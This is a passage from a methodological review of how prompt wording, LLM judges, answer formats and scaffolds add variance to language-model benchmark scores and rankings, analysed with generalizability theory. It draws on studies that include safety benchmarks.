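Brittlebench also divides the variance of each model's answers into two parts. For one model on one benchmark, let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to item *i* under condition *j* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The conditions include the original prompt. The two parts are

$$V_{\text{data}} = \text{Var}_i(\bar Y_i) \qquad V_{\text{brittleness}} = \text{mean over } i \text{ of } \text{Var}_j(Y_{ij})$$

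where $\bar Y_i$ is the share of conditions under which the model gets item *i* right. An item that it gets right in 12 of 16 conditions adds 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, to the average in $V_{\text{brittleness}}$. An item that it always gets right, or always wrong, adds nothing. A model's brittleness score is the total of $V_{\text{brittleness}}$ over all benchmarks, divided by the total of both parts.

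For most of the open-weight models, the prompt accounts for roughly half of the variance in a model's single answers. For the commercial models, it accounts for more than about a quarter. These figures are not shares of the differences between models or of the error in an average score.

For a single model, $V_{\text{brittleness}}$ combines two effects that behave differently as the benchmark gets longer. Some prompt changes shift the whole score, while others make individual items switch between right and wrong in ways that largely cancel. The published averages allow a rough estimate of the first effect. Across the 16 conditions without few-shot examples, Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. That is a variance of 0.00045, about 0.3% of the variance of a single answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation is 6.8 points, which gives a variance about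 2% of that of a single answer.

Nearly all of the brittleness score therefore comes from individual items switching. The table uses Claude's figures to show what this would mean for the average on a 1,000-item benchmark under one prompt. It treats the six benchmarks as one and uses a brittleness score of 25%.

| Source | Variance of one answer | Share | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
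| Item difficulty | 0.132 | 75% | 1.1 points |
| Items switching individually | 0.043 | 24.7% | 0.7 points |
| Shift in the whole score | 0.00045 | 0.3% | 2.1 points |

The smallest component causes the largest error because adding items does not reduce it. Romanou and colleagues describe their method as an analysis of variance with perturbations nested in items. That model has no separate term for a shift in the whole score, so an evaluator could not use its two components to predict the error of an average. An analysis meant to predict that error should treat each kind of perturbation as crossed with the items.

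The brittleness score also includes run noise, because each condition was run only once. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly regardless of the wording. Its answers will differ between conditions, and the score will count all of that variation as an effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues therefore call the prompt's share an upper bound, and say the problem particularly affects models reached through an API. Running the original prompt as many times as there are variants would show how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

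Some benchmarks have much higher brittleness scores than others. Changes to the prompt account for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty accounts for most of the variance on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, because many models have reached a similar level and robustness to small changes now distinguishes them. Guessing is another possible explanation, at least for weaker models on GPQA's difficult questions, because a model with no firm answer can change its choice after almost any alteration to the prompt.

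### Exchangeable prompt variants

In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the terms involving the prompt explain 2.7% of the variance of the mean score, or 6.1% when he refits the model on the log-odds scale. These figures are very different from Brittlebench's but do not directly contradict them, because Brittlebench's shares concern single answers and include run noise. The prompts also differed. Messing asked Claude to rephrase one instruction without changing its meaning, whereas Brittlebench includes typos, padding and added text.

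Including a fifth prompt variant, which omitted the instruction on how to format the answer, would have reversed Messing's conclusion by raising the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. If the rest of the variance stayed the same, the variance from the prompt would be about 84 times as large.

A single prompt variant can greatly increase the estimated variance. Suppose four prompts give scores of 79%, 80%, 80% and 81%. Their variance is 0.67 squared points, and their standard deviation is 0.8 points. A fifth prompt, which omits the format instruction, gives 50% because many correct answers are unreadable. The variance rises to about 180, and the standard deviation to 13.4 points. An evaluator who treated all five prompts as a random sample would expect the next rewording to change the score by many points, although the four prompts with the format instruction differ by at most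 two.

The random-effects model requires prompt variants to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any scores, the evaluator has no reason to expect one variant to do better than another. Messing's rule that variants must keep the same answer format and level of reasoning follows from this requirement. A variant without the format instruction is not exchangeable with the others because the evaluator could predict that it would produce more unreadable answers.

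Exchangeable prompts may still get different scores. An evaluator who removes a variant only because its score is unusual will underestimate how much the prompt affects scores, so the evaluator has to set the rule for including variants before seeing the results. An analyst with a good reason to study incomplete prompts can treat completeness as a fixed factor and wording as a random factor within complete and incomplete prompts. The analysis then estimates the effect of omitting the instruction separately from the effect of rewording it.

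Variants can also be too similar, which leads to underestimates of prompt variation. Claude's rephrasings of one instruction probably resemble each other more than prompts by several independent researchers would, so Messing describes his estimates as lower bounds. He also simulated prompts whose effects had variances that differed by a factor of up to eight, and found that the predicted precision of new designs was off by no more than 2%. Including a prompt with a missing format instruction would violate the equal-variance assumption much more severely.

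Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their results also depend on the set of changes they chose, since a more aggressive set would raise every brittleness score. Their set is suited to studying how models handle careless typing and stray characters. An evaluator choosing between two carefully written templates has a narrower question, and the population of prompts relevant to it does not include half-misspelled ones.

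### Incomplete instructions

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested how much prompt sensitivity comes from incomplete instructions. They compared ten minimal prompts, which present the text with little or no explanation, with ten instruction prompts, which state the task and list the possible labels. They took the minimal prompts from earlier studies, based the instruction prompts on similar sources, and used GPT-4o to generate more when they could not find ten that differed enough. Three Llama models, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, answered MMLU questions and classified film reviews and news articles. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer labels.

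| Model version | Prompts | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Minimal | 43.6% | 14.4 points |
| Base | Instruction | 57.0% | 0.6 points |
| Instruction-tuned | Minimal | 51.2% | 20.7 points |
| Instruction-tuned | Instruction | 68.9% | 0.7 points |

For both versions, the variance between minimal prompts was several hundred times the variance between instruction prompts. The model, the benchmark and the number of prompts were the same, so the difference in variance came almost entirely from the kind of prompt.

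Pecher and colleagues found that a minimal prompt often leads the model to assign very low probabilities to all the labels, so a small change in wording can reverse their order. They also trained probes on the models' internal activity and found only slight differences between minimal and more complete prompts until the final layers. This suggests that the model often has the information it needs to answer correctly, but an incomplete prompt keeps that information from appearing in the output.

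Instruction prompts did not always improve accuracy over minimal prompts. On news articles, they lowered the base models' accuracy when the evaluator compared label probabilities. On film reviews, they helped base Llama 3.1 8B but hurt the other two base models. When base Llama 3.1 8B had to write out its answer on film reviews, its accuracy with instruction prompts averaged 72.7%, but the standard deviation between prompts was still 21.3 points. Instruction tuning reduced this standard deviation to 1.3 points.

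Given these results, the 76-point range that Sclar and colleagues found may partly reflect missing instructions, since Pecher and colleagues list them among the researchers who used minimal prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues used complete instructions and still found large effects, but according to Pecher and colleagues, studies with complete instructions often needed bigger changes to the prompt to produce them.

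### Few-shot examples

Few-shot examples can reduce the effect of wording by showing the model what kind of answer to give. Pecher and colleagues added two examples per class to the minimal prompts. For instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation between prompts fell from 20.7 to 2.4 points on MMLU, and from 4.0 to 0.4 on film reviews. But for the base version, the standard deviation on film reviews rose from 7.3 to 20.0. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B also became more variable on film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 56.6%.

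Few-shot examples also had mixed effects in Brittlebench. They made the ranking of the open-weight models more stable, with average rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.97 depending on the change, compared with 0.63 to 0.91 without examples. But with examples, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points instead of 16.5, while they lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 4.2 instead of 6.7.

These comparisons show how few-shot examples affect sensitivity to other parts of the prompt, but not how much the score would change with different examples. Neither Brittlebench nor Pecher and colleagues report a variance component for the choice of examples or their order, and Messing's prompt component covers rephrased instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that reordering the examples can change the ranking of models, which shows that order has an effect but not how large it usually is.

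Messing cites a related 2025 test in which Gupta and colleagues varied the settings of Bloom, an automated evaluation tool, and compared the resulting rankings of four Claude models. The rankings agreed only moderately across few-shot settings and conversation lengths, at 0.63 to 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. That figure can change a lot with a few swaps in rank because there are only four models, and it does not separate the effect of the choice of examples from run noise.

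A G study could estimate the effects of example choice and example order by using several sets of examples and several orders of each set. Order is nested in set, because an order of one set has no counterpart in another. Five examples have 120 possible orders, so the evaluator would have to sample from them. The number of examples is better treated as a fixed factor, since evaluators deliberately choose between conditions such as no examples and five.

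With $n_s$ sets and $n_o$ orders of each, few-shot examples contribute

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mo(s)}}{n_s n_o}$$

to the relative error variance through effects that apply to all items. The first component is how well a set suits a particular model, and the second is how well an order of that set suits it. Suppose the components are 4 and 2 squared points. One set in one order contributes 6, for a standard error of 2.4 points. Ten orders of the same set reduce the contribution only to 4.2, while five sets in one order each reduce it to 1.2. Changing the set also changes the order, so new sets reduce both components.

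An evaluator can reduce this variance further by drawing new examples for each item and giving every model the same draws. With 200 items, the variance contributed by the examples falls to 6/200, or 0.03, in this case, and the standard error from the examples falls to about 0.2 points. This requires no more answers than using one set throughout, and drawing examples from a pool of solved questions is easier than writing 200 equivalent instructions. The score describes the model's average performance over random sets of examples, so it may be lower than the score with a set chosen to suit the model.

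## Variation from judges, answer formats and scaffolds

Besides the prompt, an evaluator chooses the answer format (multiple choice or free response), the judge that grades free responses, and the scaffold the model works in. Each choice usually has only a few options, and evaluators select among them deliberately, so it is less clear than with prompt rewordings whether an analyst can treat the options as a random sample.

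### Strict judges and judges who disagree

An analyst adds a judge to the crossed model in the same way as a prompt variant. For one model's answers, the grade that judge *j* gives to the answer to item *i* in one grading is

$$X_{ijr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{r(ij)}$$

The judge effect $\nu_j$ measures how lenient a judge is in general, and $\nu_{ij}$ is the judge's particular opinion of one answer.

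Suppose three judges label the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Judge A passes 94 of them. Judge B fails the same six as A and ten more, passing 84. Judge C also passes 94, but fails a different six. The pass rates of A and B differ by 10 points, which is a main effect of judge. A and C have the same pass rate but disagree about 12 answers, which is an item × judge interaction that comparing pass rates would miss.

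B's strictness also produces some interaction, because it changes the labels of ten borderline answers but not the other 90. A strict judge can't lower every score by the same amount when there are only two possible labels.

The average over $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ gradings of each answer has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

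Differences in strictness shrink only as the number of judges grows, while disagreements about particular answers also average out over items.

When the same judges grade several models, only the model × judge interaction can change the models' order, and some of this interaction is predictable. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that language models tend to give higher grades to outputs from their own family. It proposes Bayesian regressions that estimate grader effects during an ordinary evaluation, for example with a coefficient for the difference between human and model graders.

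*Same Text, Different Numbers* shows that the two kinds of judge effect can influence a result differently. Seven models from different developers scored 1,946 earnings call transcripts on 13 measures, using the same instructions. Averaged over the measures, differences between transcripts accounted for 34.4% of the variance, differences in how high the models scored overall for 33.4%, and disagreements between models about particular transcripts for 32.2%.

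With these average shares, the generalizability coefficient for ranking transcripts is 0.52 for one judge and 0.88 for the average of seven. The dependability coefficient, which applies to score levels and counts differences in judges' strictness as error, is 0.34 for one judge and 0.79 for seven. The panel of seven reached a generalizability coefficient of 0.80 on ten of the 13 individual measures, but a dependability coefficient of 0.80 on only five.

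More explicit instructions did not guarantee agreement. For one measure, the models had to count certain kinds of specific words and divide by the length of the text. Differences between transcripts accounted for only 4% of the variance in this measure, compared with 74% for sentiment, which leaves more to interpretation. Language models may be poor at counting words in texts that average 3,900 words.

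### Three judges on a safety benchmark

AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, tests whether models respond safely to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Messing gave 36 of its demonstration prompts to four models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. He dropped three refusals, and three judges labelled each of the remaining 141 responses as safe or unsafe under several wordings of their instructions. He treats each response as an item in his analysis.

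| Source | Share of the variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within hazard categories | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% |
| Everything else, including prompt wording | about 6% |

These are shares of the variance of the average safe rate, not of a single label. His formula divides the item × judge component by 141 times as many draws as the judge component. Working back from the shares, the item × judge component must be about 54 times as large as the judge component in a single label. Disagreements over particular responses are therefore the main concern when a judge filters individual messages, while the judges' strictness matters more when reporting an average safe rate.

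Adding responses would not reduce the judge and prompt × judge terms, which together make up 56% of the variance. Even an unlimited number of responses would lower the standard error by only about a quarter. Adding judges reduces all three terms that involve judges, which account for 73% of the variance, or between 68% and 83% when Messing leaves out one judge. However, each new judge has to grade every response.

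The main effect of the wording of the judges' instructions accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance, but the interaction between wording and judge accounts for 12.4%. Rewording the instructions makes some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the changes largely cancel across the panel. They can't cancel when there is only one judge, so rewording could change the safe rate a lot.

Three judges are too few for a precise estimate of the variance between judges. The shares also depend on this set of responses, 94% of which were safe, so most of the variation came from a few borderline cases. Messing's model has no term for the interaction between the tested model and the judge, so the results show how uncertain the overall safe rate is, but not whether other judges would rank the four models differently.

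The shares do not describe the official AILuminate grades either. Version 1.0 used an ensemble of judges, and since version 1.2 MLCommons has used a deterministic evaluator that it trained itself. Messing discloses that he is an MLCommons contractor and that MLCommons funded his salary for this work.

### Rewording a judge's instructions

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judge instructions in more detail. They took the original instructions for a range of grading tasks, such as judging dialogue quality or answer correctness, and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. People who compared the versions generally considered them equivalent. Five judge models then graded the same material with all five versions at near-zero temperature.

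The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the grades match and 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance. Five repetitions with the same instructions gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average kappa was 0.40 in the main results table but 0.24 in the paper's text. Ten human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases had a kappa of 0.80.

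Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.69 when judges checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence and 0.28 when they graded open-ended answers from 1 to 10. In its usual form, kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as complete disagreement, so a fine scale tends to lower it even when the grades are close.

A low kappa is compatible with the tiny main effect of wording in Messing's analysis, because kappa falls whenever individual grades change, while the average stays the same if as many grades rise as fall. However, Subasic and colleagues report that rewording can reverse the order of models in some settings. Run noise can be as disruptive as rewording. When they kept the instructions fixed but raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39.

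### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

An evaluator can avoid judges by giving models a list of answers to choose from, but this may change what the test measures. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (revised October 2026), David Gringras had five models answer 220 items both with and without such a list. The safety items came from BBQ, a test of social bias; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinions.

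| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of non-sycophantic answers) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Listing the options helped on MMLU, where a model can recognise an answer it might not recall. On the sycophancy test, it may have hurt by showing the model the answer that agrees with the user. The result for facts about AI comes from only ten items, and its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

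The two formats also had different graders. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice replies, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended ones with separate instructions for each benchmark. A lenient judge could therefore have produced part of the gap without any difference in the models' behaviour. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient grades, but another language model carried it out. Having Gemini 3 Flash also grade the multiple-choice replies would help to separate the two explanations, because its grades could be compared with the program's on the same replies.

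Converting the questions to open-ended form also caused problems, because some MMLU items still referred to the removed options. Excluding three such items reduced the advantage of multiple choice in direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

Even a simple scoring program can cause errors of this size. In a side experiment, one program read the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which produced a gap of 48 points between two agent frameworks. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. In the main study, taking the last answer marker in a reply rather than the first raised Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%, because the model often discussed several options before choosing.

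The format also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.2 had the best multiple-choice score for sycophancy, at 57.1%, and scored 60.0% on the open-ended version. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, which put it first. The results therefore show a model × format interaction as well as a main effect of format, though part of the interaction could come from a judge that favours certain models.

### How a small main effect can hide a large interaction

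Gringras's main study tested six models on four safety benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, sycophancy, and a combined set of prompts that checks whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy can then revise.
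- Map-reduce splits the question into parts, has separate calls answer them, and combines the results.

After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored answers. The average safety rate was 75.9% for direct calls, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. The rate was 7.3 points lower with map-reduce than with direct calls, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Gringras had built his test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, but the difference was still 5.6 points when that model was excluded.

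| Source | Share of the variance of a single answer |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

A loss of 7.3 points is consistent with a 0.5% share of the variance because single answers vary so much that even a large change in the average explains little of their variance. The four averages have a variance of about 9 squared points. A single answer, scored as safe or unsafe with an average safety rate of about 74%, has a variance of about 1,940 squared points. The ratio is slightly less than 0.5%.

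The benchmark's share of the variance is about 33 times the scaffold's, mostly because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. In direct calls, the models averaged 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. This difference doesn't affect comparisons between models tested on the same benchmarks.

The main effect also leaves out how much scaffolds affect individual models. The next table shows the share of non-sycophantic answers for the five models with usable data.

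| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |

The average change is less than half a point, but the individual changes have a standard deviation of 13 points. With about 500 items for each score, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points. Opus falls from first place to third, and Llama 4's distance from the leader shrinks from 38 points to 16.

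This reversal is largely hidden in the table of variance shares because the model × scaffold row averages over the benchmarks, and map-reduce affects Opus and Llama 4 differently on the others. Most of the reversal is a three-way interaction between model, scaffold and benchmark, which the analysis includes in "everything else". When Gringras added that interaction, it accounted for about 0.8% of the variance.

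Part of the map-reduce effect is a change of answer format. Gringras traced the calls for a sample of 150 questions, half of which offered answer options. Almost none of those options reached the calls that answered the parts, and only the final call received the complete question. He then used 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA to test a version that gave the options to every call. It recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4.

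### The reliability of a combined safety score

Gringras also asked whether a model's average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds would reliably rank it against others. He treated both facets as random and used the five models with complete data, which gave a safety rate for each of 80 combinations. The generalizability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{4} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{4} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{msb}}{16}}$$

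where *m*, *s* and *b* stand for model, scaffold and benchmark. The estimated variance between models was 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the coefficient was 0.251. Together these figures imply a standard error of 4.5 points, which is larger than the typical difference between a model and the average. Two models' combined scores would have to differ by almost 13 points for the gap to exceed what sampling error would normally produce.

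The model × benchmark interaction was the largest component, at 58.8% of the variance that involves the models. The published figures imply that its standard deviation is about 8 points and that it causes more than four-fifths of the relative error. A model that resists social bias well may still be sycophantic, so its combined score depends on which benchmarks the evaluator picked.

For a design with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, Gringras projected a coefficient of 0.51. Nearly all of the improvement would come from adding benchmarks. The same variance components give roughly 0.27 for 8 scaffolds with the original 4 benchmarks, and 0.47 for 12 benchmarks with the original 4 scaffolds.

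All of these figures are very uncertain because they come from five models. Gringras resampled the models 10,000 times and obtained a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879 for the coefficient. The coefficient rose to 0.58 when he dropped the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 when he used REML to include the sixth model. These data therefore can't establish whether combined safety scores are reliable, so a ranking based on such a score would have little support.

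The coefficient also depends on whether benchmarks are treated as random. Treating these four as a fixed set raises it to nearly 0.9. That would support a claim about a model's average on these four tests, but not a general claim about the model's safety.

If a model must reach a certain safety score before release, the relevant measure of reliability is the dependability coefficient, which Gringras doesn't report. It would be much lower if benchmarks were treated as random. The four benchmarks' average scores in direct calls have a standard deviation of about 25 points, so choosing four others could easily move every model's combined score by 13 points. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for a named set of benchmarks.

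### Scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0

On agent benchmarks, the scaffold is a necessary part of the test, because a model can't carry out command-line tasks without one. Messing found a standard deviation of 3.5 points for the model × scaffold interaction on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using only combinations with matching settings so that other differences in set-up would not count as scaffold effects.

With an interaction of that size, an evaluator who compares two models on one shared scaffold would need a gap of almost 10 points to expect it to hold on other scaffolds, even with unlimited tasks. Averaging over all six scaffolds would lower the required gap to 4 points.

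Messing found that the intervals of all neighbouring models overlap. Overlap is a cautious test for a difference, since two models can differ by a statistically significant amount even when their separate intervals overlap slightly. The result shows that the order of adjacent models on the leaderboard is poorly supported, but models several places apart may still differ clearly.

The interaction is smaller than the one between direct calls and map-reduce on sycophancy, which has a standard deviation of about 9 points on the same scale. The benchmarks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the Terminal-Bench scaffolds are all designed to help the model complete the task, while map-reduce often removes part of the question.

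### Random or fixed deployment settings

An analyst can treat scaffolds as random if the result should apply to a larger population of scaffolds and the tested ones are exchangeable. Terminal-Bench comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Many readers of its leaderboard will use a model in an untested scaffold and want to know how well it is likely to do there. The variance between the tested scaffolds gives them a rough idea of how far the model's score might fall from its average across those scaffolds, if theirs is a similar general-purpose scaffold.

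A prediction interval based on tested scaffolds can miss a new scaffold of a different kind. Gringras found average safety rates of 75.9% for direct calls, 75.1% for ReAct and 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold. If these three were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next scaffold would run from 72.9% to 77.8%. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, below the interval. The calculation accounts for having only three scaffolds, but not for the fact that map-reduce removes the answer options.

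An evaluator who can predict such a difference should test that setting as a fixed case. A company that knows which scaffold it will use should do the same, because it needs the score for that scaffold rather than an average over others. If it plans to use several, it should report each one separately. On TruthfulQA, the multi-agent scaffold raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 9.7 points and map-reduce lowered it by 37.8, so an average of the two would not describe what users of either system would get.

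Answer formats are fixed because there are only a few and they often measure different skills. A judge can be random or fixed. An organisation that always uses the same judge can treat it as fixed, and the judge's strictness won't affect comparisons over time. But repeated grading can't show whether the judge is too strict. Testing that requires answers with labels that people have checked.

Many scaffolds have both a fixed and a random part. A name such as "map-reduce" covers many implementations, whose results can differ widely. On the same 50 BBQ items, Gringras's map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a software library for agents, lowered it by 4. In the LangChain version, every call could see the original question. The instructions inside a scaffold can also affect accuracy. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls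 constant and told the model to check its answers aggressively for bias. Compared with direct calls, accuracy on BBQ fell by 2.3 points for Opus and by 22.0 for Mistral, mostly because the models began to answer that the passage did not contain the information, even when it did.

With only one implementation of each type of scaffold, an evaluator can't tell whether a result comes from the type or from the implementation. A better G study would treat type as a fixed factor and test several independently built scaffolds nested within each type. The analysis could then estimate separate averages for scaffolds that pass on the whole question and scaffolds that split it, as well as the variation between scaffolds of the same type.

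## Whether prompt and run variation rival the differences between models

To judge a ranking of models, an evaluator should compare the variance between the models' true averages with the relative error variance of the design that produced the ranking. Some researchers conclude that the prompt, or random variation between runs, matters as much as the choice of model, but they usually base this on shares of the variance of a single score.

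Variance shares for a single score include shifts shared by all models, which cancel in a ranking, and run noise, which mostly averages out over many answers. The evaluation's design therefore determines whether prompt and run variation rivals the differences between models.

### Originality and number of ideas

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and collected 100 responses from each model to each prompt. An automated scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and they averaged these ratings to get each response's originality score. They measured fluency as the number of ideas in a response.

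The first and last columns of the table show the published shares of variance, except for the fluency interaction, which is the remainder. The middle column is recalculated from the published means and standard deviations, using only the baseline prompt and four minor changes to it.

| Source | Originality, ten prompts | Originality, baseline and minor changes | Fluency, ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
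| Model | 40.9% | 66% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 6% | 10.8% |
| Run noise | 10.6% | 18% | 33.7% |

The prompt's share for originality falls from 36% to about 10% because the other five prompts are not paraphrases of the baseline. One gives an example, one asks for step-by-step thinking, one asks the model to think across domains such as art and survival, one warns against generic ideas, and one tells the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. The last three raised average originality from the baseline's 3.49 to between 3.81 and 3.89. An evaluator could have predicted that asking for unusual ideas would produce more of them, so these prompts are not exchangeable with the baseline, and the 36% mostly measures how well models respond to different instructions.

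Even 10% may be too high for rewording alone. The four minor changes are a new phrasing, a formatting rule, a different order of information and added typos. The rephrased and reordered prompts also ask for inventive ideas, and they had the highest averages of the four.

With one shared prompt and one response per model, the relative error for originality is the interaction plus run noise, or 22.6% of single-score variance. This is a little over half the model variance and gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.64. For fluency, the relative error is 44.5% and the coefficient is 0.54, so fluency is the less reliable basis for a ranking, even though the prompt accounts for only 4% of its variance.

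| Design, per model | Coefficient for originality | Coefficient for fluency |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one response | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| One prompt, 100 responses | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Ten prompts, one response each | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Ten responses spread over ten prompts give a more reliable ranking than 100 responses to one prompt. These coefficients apply only to ideas about plastic bottles, the only object the study used.

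About half of the model-by-prompt interaction for originality comes from the prompt that calls the model the most creative person on the planet. Grok 4.1 ranked first with that prompt and 11th with the step-by-step prompt, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with all ten prompts.

### Why other studies reach different conclusions

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, sixteen models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons. The prompt's main effect accounts for only 2% of the variance, compared with 7% for the model. However, this is the variance of the squared difference between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, not of the ratings themselves. A prompt that makes all ratings more generous can increase this error for some lessons and reduce it for others.

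The two studies' results are much closer for the components that affect rankings. The model variance is about 3.4 times the model × prompt variance for originality and about 3.5 times for the rating errors, though the second ratio is rough because it comes from rounded shares of 7% and 2%. The 95% interval for the prompt's main effect in the rating study runs from 0 to 58%, so that effect may not be small.

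The largest prompt-related component there, at 14%, is the interaction of model, prompt and transcript. It would mostly average out if a researcher compared models over many lessons, but it would remain in full for a school that wants a rating of one lesson.

The study with the most prompts also has an outcome that averages over many items. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), six models scored the research quality of 2,780 journal articles under 58 prompts. The outcome was the correlation between a model's scores and those of one human expert. The paper concludes from a chart that model choice usually matters more than prompt choice, but it does not estimate variance components. The table gives the results for five of the models and omits Gemma3, which scored each article ten times per prompt instead of once.

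| Model | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Mean of the 58 correlations | Correlation after averaging scores over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (small version) | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Magistral | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The prompt hardly affects ChatGPT's lead, because ChatGPT's lowest correlation is about as high as Qwen3's highest. The prompt matters much more for Llama 4 Scout, which could rank anywhere from second place to last place depending on which one is used. Llama also rises from fourth place to second when the correlation is calculated from each article's average score over all the prompts. Noise in individual scores weakens a correlation, and averaging over more prompts reduces that noise, so some of the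 apparent difference between models was due to noise.

Prompt and model also interacted strongly. Prompts that worked well for Gemma3 tended to work badly for ChatGPT, and vice versa, with a correlation of −0.68 across the 58 prompts. For example, telling the model to base its score on the title and abstract helped ChatGPT but hurt Gemma3. An evaluator who chose a prompt by testing it on only one of these models would put the other at a disadvantage.

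Noise looks largest when the score is a single answer to a single question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, on topics such as abortion, national pride and the importance of God. For each model and question they calculated

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

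where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation over ten seeds with one prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over 30 system prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The system prompts differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. This noise-to-signal ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that had enough answers, and its median was 0.87.

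The ratio overstates the combined noise because it adds standard deviations, when only the variances of independent sources add. If both noise terms are 0.6 times the spread between models, the ratio is 1.2, but the combined noise is only 0.85 times the spread. A ratio of 0.87 corresponds to a reliability between 0.57 and 0.73 for one answer, depending on how the noise divides between seeds and prompts. The prompt term also includes shifts that all the models share, which would cancel if the models were compared under one prompt. However, the set-up recorded no seed noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its ratios are too low.

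The median ratio varied by question, from 0 for an index of autonomy to 1.38 for abortion. Individual models can be unstable even when the median is low. The median was 0.57 for whether homosexuality is justifiable, partly because four models always gave the highest possible answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer than it had under the reference prompt for 25 of the 29 other prompts.

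### The range of models compared
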